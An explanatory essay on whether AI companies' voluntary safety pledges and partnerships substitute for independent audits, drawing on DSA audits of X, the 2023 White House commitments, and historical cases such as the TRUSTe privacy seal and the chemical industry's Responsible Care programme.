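# Corporate endorsement without audits: how industry partnerships can weaken AI safety standards

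## The difference between endorsing a safety standard and being audited against it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often endorse voluntary safety standards by signing a pledge, joining a coalition, announcing a partnership with a respected nonprofit or displaying a certificate. In an audit, an independent party uses evidence the public never sees to assess the company against stated criteria, and its conclusion may well be unfavourable. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because both publicly associate a company with a standard. Critics worry that an endorsement can give a company the trust that only an audit would justify, and so reduce the pressure to check whether it meets the standard.

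In February 2024, X (formerly Twitter) and 26 other companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a promise to fight AI-generated content that deceives voters (Munich Security Conference, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*). In May, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done. On detecting AI content, X replied that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but described no specific mechanism, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The Center graded each company on its own account of what it had done, because the signatories had agreed on no measures of progress and the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them. When the Center sent its own request for information, 12 of the 27 companies answered.

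The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create and to undergo an independent audit, both at least once a year, according to the European Ombudsman's summary. Ten staff from the consulting firm FTI worked on X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which goes through the law article by article. X had stated that its tool for reporting illegal content was accessible only within the EU. The auditors tried it and found that it worked worldwide, which broke no rule but showed that the statement was wrong. They also reported that they could not gather enough evidence to decide whether X handled users' reports promptly and without favouritism.

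The audit was harsher on the duty to assess and reduce risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared the first nineteen DSA audits and found that only FTI's reached negative conclusions on that duty. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it for the auditor. Readers of X's letter to Senator Warner could not have discovered such a failure from the letter alone.

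### From "ethics washing" to "audit-washing"

Critics were calling empty endorsement "ethics washing" before most AI pledges existed. Wagner (2018) used the phrase in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* and credited it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had come to treat ethics as the soft option, which made it a new name for industry self-regulation. In one example, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Another example is the European Commission's plan to draw up AI ethics guidelines from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for companies to respect the rights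 already in the Charter.

Wagner's six minimum criteria for taking an ethics code seriously include independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the code and the law conflict. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite error of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word.

Many people who distrusted ethics codes wanted audits instead, but by 2022 audits had critics too. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) adopted the term "audit-washing" for using a weak, narrow or dependent audit to gain trust it does not justify. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, published a fuller version, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which includes the case of HireVue. HireVue sold AI hiring software and advertised it as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors'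 independence and how much of the product the audit had covered, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

### Terms

A *standard* is a written criterion for acceptable conduct, such as the framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit uses to judge government algorithms on governance, data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. In an *endorsement*, a company publicly backs a standard, as Anthropic did by adding its name to the Munich list, or a respected body publicly backs a company. In a *marketing partnership*, two organisations gain reputation by being seen to work together on safety. A company can also use one endorsement to support another. The Brennan Center found that Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of a different coalition as evidence that it was keeping its Munich promises, but gave no concrete details.

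A *pledge* is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own. In 2023, for example, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would attack their own models to find flaws before releasing them. An *enforceable obligation* is a duty that a regulator, a court or a contract partner can compel a company to meet or punish it for breaking. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, became enforceable in December 2026.

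A *self-report* is a company's own unchecked account of what it has done, such as X's letter to Senator Warner. *Certification* is an outside body's statement that a company or product meets a named standard, such as a certificate that an AI developer's management system conforms to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

The Dutch court carried out an *audit*, in the sense given at the start, when it tested nine government algorithms and, in March 2022, announced that six had failed. At least two auditors examined each agency, using documents, interviews and observation. *Auditability* means that an outsider with suitable access could establish whether a company has met its duty. A bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 would have made algorithms that decide on jobs, credit or housing auditable by requiring businesses to keep the inputs, the model and the bias tests behind each decision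 for five years.

Much outside testing of AI is valuable but falls short of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organisation, from verification, which confirms a particular claim. The audits it proposes for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, combine verification with evaluation against relevant standards and rely on deep access to non-public information. It also grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before such terms were settled practice. OpenAI supplied the model, its raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it posted. To its credit, METR disclosed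 all this at the top of its post. But measuring a model under those terms differs from judging whether a company has met a standard.

### Five questions to ask of any safety commitment

For any audit, Goodman and Trehu proposed asking who conducts it, what it covers, and why and how it is done. Five related questions apply to pledges and partnerships as well as audits.

1. Is the duty specific enough to be failed? The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 agreed to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged the wording so vague that a bounty could exclude many problems with the models and arguably still comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bounties that left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past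 its safeguards. Laws can be vague as well. Companies certainly do fail DSA audits: Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, from a magazine of KPMG, a firm that sells these audits, counts 19 platforms with negative opinions in 2025. Yet on the open-ended duty to assess and reduce risks, Albert found that most first-round auditors had no benchmark to apply, checked that the paperwork existed, and gave a pass.

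2. Who can see the evidence? In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company named four organisations and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offered them source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment required. That is a lot by the industry's habits. It is also less than an employee gets. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. Evidence can also go missing earlier,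 when the company decides what to examine. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the platform.

3. Who does the checking, and who chooses and pays the checker? After FTI's negative conclusions X declined to carry out its recommendations on risk and hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold judgment, in many cases, where the European Commission is already investigating, and BDO duly withheld it. Nothing in the DSA forbids the switch, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The trouble is that the company under examination picks the replacement. Money matters too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose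 AI*, warn that many AI assessors are small enough to depend on the developers they assess. They recall Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and looked away from signs of fraud.

4. Are the results published? OpenAI's new assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. X blacked out parts of its own risk report, and the Commission refused to release them without examining the document individually. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* records the Ombudsman's ruling against that refusal in May 2026. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a safeguard can help people to break it. Brundage and colleagues would let the public read a summary or redacted version while boards, and in some cases regulators, get the whole report.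 Much then depends on who makes the cuts.

5. What follows from failure? Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 and got an 89-page report in 2020 that was scathing about its decisions. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted, and, as the German Marshall Fund paper points out, no mechanism existed to make it. Even a legally required audit can leave a company unmoved for a while. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and the site still refuses site-wide age verification, as Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report. It takes a regulator to change that. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, on the strength of its own investigation. X must now commission an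 audit of its fixes to the advertising database and researchers' data access, and carry out any recommendations in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. In 2024 it could ignore its auditor's recommendations.

### The case for endorsement, and the case against

The best argument for voluntary endorsement starts from how little is known about managing AI risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that the field could easily take decades to mature through research alone. Rules written too early may be bad, but waiting means living with the risk. Karnofsky proposes treating a safety commitment like a software company's first product, by releasing a rough version, watching how it works, and improving it. On this view, early commitments will be vague and thinly justified,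 so critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they list and eventually resolve open questions.

Voluntary pledges can also help lawmakers. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 pledges were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see a prototype at work. Brundage and colleagues, who are critical of self-reporting, think that early habits of access and disclosure can act as "soft law" and shape what formal oversight can later require. The elections accord also gave willing companies an occasion to report what they had done, and six of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded to all three requests for information that the Brennan Center tracked. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 2026. That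 pledge had helped independent researchers gain some access, though not full access.

The counterargument is that endorsement displaces the measures it is supposed to prepare for. Wagner argued that it can displace law by letting a government treat a problem as handled. It can also displace checking, because signatories receive praise on the day they sign. The Brennan Center praised the elections accord in 2024, and a year later concluded that many signatories had enjoyed the goodwill without having to account for what they did next. Unchecked endorsement also creates what economists call adverse selection, because it tends to attract those who most need its cover. Brundage and colleagues observe that careful developers pay for real safety work, while careless ones can make much the same claims at lower cost.

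X's blue checkmark is a small example of a badge that stayed in use after the original identity checks ended. Twitter had confirmed people's identities before marking their accounts "verified". X kept the mark's appearance but began selling it to anonymous subscribers. The European Commission calculated that human review of an application took an average of between 53 and 79 seconds, according to Fabbri (2026) in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

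Karnofsky's argument is strong where nobody yet knows what good practice is, but much weaker where the duty is plain. No one needs a decade of research to know that a chatbot should not produce sexual images of children, yet according to Vergnolle, Grok users generated and spread at least 23,000 of them on X in late 2025 and early 2026. Trial and error also depends on somebody noticing the errors. If only the company holds the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it revised a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment had become inconvenient.

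Adding an auditor is not enough either, as the first DSA audits showed when auditors checked compliance with a vague duty by reviewing paperwork. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms, and that the design of the institutions around them needs as much attention. Whether pledges tend to lead to such institutions or forestall them is partly an empirical question, and there are measurements from the privacy and chemical industries, which tried pledges long before AI companies did.

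## What happened to earlier pledges in privacy and chemicals

Two voluntary programmes outside AI ran long enough for researchers to measure what they achieved. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, which its founders saw as an alternative to regulation. American chemical companies hoped the Responsible Care code of conduct would repair their reputation, which had collapsed in the 1980s.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

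Websites that joined TRUSTe paid up to $7,999 a year to show its logo to visitors, as Microsoft and eBay did. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such seals over comprehensive privacy rules. Companies seem to have found the seal worth the money, since hundreds renewed year after year and could easily test its effect by showing it to only some visitors.

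TRUSTe did little checking and relied mainly on what applicants told it. At first, it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reported that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004, it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared the company. The New York Attorney General's lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its own privacy policy.

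Edelman examined whether the seal was evidence that a site could be trusted. A seal gives a sensible visitor reason to trust a site more only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. To measure trustworthiness, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

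Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of some 528,000 sites without it. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of domain. It also remained among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

The seal's early members were more trustworthy. Edelman took old membership lists from the Internet Archive and checked how the sites on them scored in the newer data. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 (a longer list than the 924, which included only the web's more popular sites). Edelman's explanation is that users learn slowly, so later members could benefit for years from the good reputation that early members gave the seal.

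TRUSTe replied on its blog that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It added that, of four dubious members Edelman had named, two had left the programme and a third had appeared on the list because of a database error. Its objection to using SiteAdvisor as a measure has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail or bundled adware, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. Edelman's result shows how well the seal predicted the things visitors cared about, but not how well members followed TRUSTe's own rules.

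TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, claimed on its website that it recertified every member every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and charged it with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had also let clients keep calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. In March 2015 the FTC finalized an order that barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to report in more detail on its work certifying children's privacy and to keep records of that work for ten years (FTC, 2015).

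The FTC relied on a ban on deceiving consumers, which also covers what AI companies tell the public. It did not have to show that any certified site had misused anyone's data, because the claim "every year" could be proved false by counting. A general assurance that members deserve trust would have been much harder to prosecute.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal belonging to the Better Business Bureau, had a better record. It required applicants to join a local bureau and to have a satisfactory history of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about seven expected at the failure rate of uncertified sites, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. The programme was also slow and small. It issued 631 certificates in all and had closed to new applicants by the time Edelman published.

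### Adverse selection and free riding

A hypothetical example shows how a safety pledge with lax checks can attract companies that don't comply with it. Suppose signing the pledge costs a company 1 unit and brings in 5 units of sales and goodwill. A company that signs, fails to comply and gets caught loses 10. Complying would cost a well-prepared company 3 and an unprepared one 6.

The prepared company ends up with 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 if it signs and complies. The unprepared company would end up with 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, so it never complies. Either company can instead sign and pretend to comply, which is worth 5 − 1 − 10*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. The prepared company prefers complying to pretending when *p* exceeds 0.3, because 4 − 10*p* is then less than 1. The unprepared company stops signing when *p* exceeds 0.4, because 4 − 10*p* is then less than 0.

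| Chance of getting caught | Value of signing and pretending | Prepared company | Unprepared company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | signs and pretends | signs and pretends |
| 0.2 | 2 | signs and pretends | signs and pretends |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | signs and complies | signs and pretends |
| 0.5 | −1 | signs and complies | does not sign |

With no chance of getting caught, both companies sign and neither complies, even though moderate scrutiny would have made the prepared one comply. When the chance of getting caught is between 0.3 and 0.4, one signer complies and the other pretends to, and the public cannot tell which is which. A signature proves compliance only when that chance is above 0.4. If the penalty were 2 instead of 10, the prepared company would pretend even when it was certain to be caught.

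When nobody checks, the badge in this example is uninformative because every company has it. TRUSTe's badge was worse than uninformative, and adverse selection explains how that can happen. Suppose the prepared company is already famous and trusted, so the badge brings it only 0.5. It will not pay 1 for that. The unprepared company, which the public has no other reason to trust, still gains 5 and signs, so the only companies with the badge are those that do not comply.

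Free riding can ruin a badge even when every member could comply cheaply. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often hurts the whole industry, not just the company at fault. Suppose ten companies share a badge that is worth 5 to each of them if all comply. Signing costs each company 1, complying costs another 3, and each company that doesn't comply lowers the badge's value by 0.5 for all ten. A company that skips compliance saves 3 and loses 0.5, while the other nine lose 4.5 between them. If all ten skip it, the badge is worth nothing and each company has lost the 1 it spent on signing, whereas each would have come out 1 ahead if all had complied.

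### Responsible Care

After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed chemical companies in general. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership.

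The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but set no level of pollution. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could in principle have met by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and after a decade the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

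*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the Responsible Care programme using data that existed because of a separate law. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size had had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they had signed a pledge. King and Lenox assembled ten years of these reports, up to 1996, from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care, and in 1996, 160 did.

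Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report to the EPA. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic and 5,000 pounds for the least, so a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much. Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. To account for this, King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow sector and year, then scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

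Members were dirtier than other companies in the same sectors, and they also worked in dirtier sectors. This is limited evidence of adverse selection, because companies already in the association in 1989 had to adopt the code whether or not they wanted its cover. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence because they chose to join. They too were dirtier for their sector than those that stayed out, though the link was weaker. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to take part at the start. King and Lenox suggest that a company like Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from a general clean-up even if others free-ride on it.

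After 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind each year by about 0.045 of a standard deviation among comparable plants. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, comparing each company only with itself over time to remove any lasting differences between companies that the data don't capture. The estimate was still unfavorable to membership, but it was no longer statistically significant. Because this test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

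The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which made Responsible Care look successful, but most of the acceleration in reductions came from companies outside the programme. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked best on companies that had not joined, by turning outside pressure on them. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more conscientiously and so looked dirtier than they were.

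The code seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that participating in Responsible Care made accidents less likely. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. That would give companies a reason to prevent accidents even with less oversight.

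### What changed once outsiders had to certify members

By 2002, only 25% of the Responsible Care code's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in the late 1980s, because regulation had caught up, according to Quality Digest. Few outsiders recognised or supported the programme, and some wanted independent oversight. Members argued intensely over whether to accept third-party certification. A vice president of Responsible Care responded to the research in a student newspaper article, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would now verify a new security programme. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

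In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the 2000 study with directly helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". But a later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the 2005 certification requirement. It found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

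An average can conceal individual plants that improved, and companies may have made the easy reductions before 2005. But the more likely explanation is that certifiers only had to certify management systems. A company can have a sound system, with targets, meetings and a responsible executive, and still emit as much as before. The first DSA audits had a similar weakness. An experiment in Gujarat, India, showed that outside checks can reduce pollution when auditors measure the pollution itself and the polluter does not choose the auditors.

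Responsible Care membership did bring companies one measurable benefit. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that government inspectors made fewer planned workplace-safety inspections of members than of other companies, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are those scheduled without any recent trouble at the site. The relief was limited, because the overall chance of an inspection did not fall. Still, the finding counts against the hope that a pledge will supplement official scrutiny. In the worked example, a badge that also made its holder less likely to get caught would weaken the only reason either company had to comply.

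### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Real companies seem to respond differently to detection and punishment, although in the example doubling either one has the same effect on a pretender. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that promised to regulate themselves followed through. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

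Short and Toffel think enforcement can either support or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. If so, a manager who volunteers is more committed than one who signs under duress. A simpler explanation is that companies facing threats sign to make the threats go away, then lose interest. Either way, a government that extracts a pledge by threatening penalties and then stops monitoring should not expect much. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can do some of the monitoring too. But they need information to do it, and in the chemical industry it took compulsory emissions reports to provide that.

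In the Tuck School of Business article, King puts more weight on threats, listing pressure from campaigners or the prospect of government regulation among the things that make voluntary programmes effective. The two views are compatible if the threat applies to the whole industry rather than to a single company as it signs. The American nuclear industry is the best example. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members' plants. Twice it sent its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. They also note that it had few members, that regulation had already dampened competition between them, and that a powerful regulator backed it, all advantages that Responsible Care lacked.

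### Whether voluntary action makes people want less regulation

Weak pledges do more harm when they influence legislators and the public. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. In all three groups, relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced support for stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

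The activists' response is the most surprising, since they might have been expected to recognize that the gesture was modest. But supporting a rule in an experiment is not the same as passing one, and the effect does not appear in every experiment. In some, announcements of new corporate practices increased support for a law requiring them, depending on people's politics. This may be because a company's announcement can persuade people that a problem exists.

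TRUSTe's history is at least consistent with private seals displacing legislation. The FTC chose to back the seals in 1999. That same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped found TRUSTe, told the agency it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. The FTC brought its case against TRUSTe fifteen years later. Nobody can say whether Congress would have passed a general privacy law without the seals.

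No one appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI pledges, though it would be fairly easy. Researchers could tell some legislators or voters about a voluntary safety agreement, tell others nothing, and ask both groups what laws they want. The results from environmental policy give some reason for concern. Malhotra and colleagues found that joint action by a whole industry reduced the demand for regulation most, and the leading AI companies have often signed pledges together, as they did at the White House in 2023.

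## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies have twice pledged at the White House to develop the technology safely. In 2023, under President Biden, they made eight commitments but assigned no one to check them. In September 2026, under President Trump, six companies signed a shorter document that provides for outside audits. Researchers have measured how well companies kept the 2023 promises, at least on paper. The 2026 promises have deadlines at the end of December and January.

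### Eight commitments, sixteen companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the three-page set of commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concerned product safety. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more concerned security: the companies would reward outsiders who reported flaws and protect their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

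The remaining four pledges were meant to earn public trust. The companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images so people could recognise them, to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, to research risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and to use AI on problems like climate change and cancer.

These promises did not cover products already on sale, and they covered only some new models. The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording excluded a new model that only matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. When the September group joined, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

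The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. That briefly seemed close when Biden signed an executive order later in 2023 that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, which the order had started to replace.

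### What the companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the signatories kept their word. The researchers turned the three-page pledge into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. They looked for answers only in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, policies and bug bounty pages. They excluded press reports and leaks, and used an AI search tool to find documents they might have missed.

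A company earned a point when its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. To get the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, it had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the four researchers each answered all 480 questions separately, 30 for each company, and all four settled any disagreements.

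OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM, at 53%, was the only other company to score above half. Apple came last with four points, or 13%.

The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper. Its abstract gives 54%, the journal's web page 52% and the preprint 53%. The 53.3% fits the paper's other averages, provided that Adobe scored 50% and not the 36.7% listed beside its name.

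| Commitment | Questions | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Share information on risks | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum for sharing; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government access to their models |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 8 companies scored zero |
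| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 14 companies got full marks, many because they made no such models |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it had helped citizens to understand AI |

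The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points out of three, and nobody got all three. Anthropic alone disclosed a programme to guard against theft by its own staff. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, which cannot be right. With eleven zeros and no full marks, the average could not exceed 21%.)

Some of those zeros are less alarming than others. The commitment concerned proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. A few signatories hardly developed models. Wang and colleagues think it was a mistake to ask the same things of such different companies, and recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

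Market pressure explains some of the high scores. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also how it sells them. Rewards for reporting flaws should also have been easy to document, since companies must publicize them to attract reports, yet the average score for them was only 34%.

### What a score for disclosure can show

These scores measure what a company has told the public, which can understate or overstate what it has done. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, so as not to help thieves, gets zero. It may have broken no promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points by describing how they restrict access to their weights, but nobody tested whether the restrictions work.

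A score of zero is still informative. At least one company answered each of the questions about weights, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. Readers could not tell from Nvidia's publications whether it had protected its weights as promised. The study provides good evidence of this problem with auditability, but much less evidence about how safe any of the companies are.

Companies earned some of their points for keeping the pledges by joining or partnering with other organizations. All 16 got credit for taking part in a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues withheld a separate point because they could not tell whether members shared anything about risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety nonprofits, although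 the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it.

Points for labelling audio and images also inflated some companies' total scores. Companies that made no audio or image models could receive all four points, worth 13 percentage points of the final score. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84% on this commitment, still the highest of any commitment.

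The two scorers gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 76%, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half the answers were yes. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording. It is unclear, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy". If two researchers who studied the pledges line by line disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, a company's own managers will also find it hard to judge whether they have kept their promises.

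It is hard to tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 earned the same point as one that started because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. TRUSTe's early members were also better than its later ones, but the gap between the White House signatories has other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments. Apple had only about five months between signing and scoring.

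Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. In this case, membership did go with better disclosure. Membership itself was the main evidence for one of the 30 points, but one point cannot explain a ten-point gap. The largest AI developers probably had more reason to join the forum and more to publish.

Several companies have also assessed their own compliance. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted those documents under public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI. Anthropic did better, with a web page listing each commitment beside what it has done about it. The page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it does not prove that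 Anthropic has kept its promises. Wang and colleagues want every signatory of a public pledge to produce something similar, perhaps six months after signing.

### Asking the companies directly

Relying on published documents can miss good answers that a company would give if asked. Reviewers of two pledges tried asking companies directly. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original White House signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. This is close to the result from the 30 questions.

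The Brennan Center likewise questioned signatories of the Munich elections accord, and 15 of the 27 did not answer. Not answering a direct question is harder to excuse than leaving information off a website, though it still does not prove that a company did nothing. The replies are also limited as evidence because they are self-reports.

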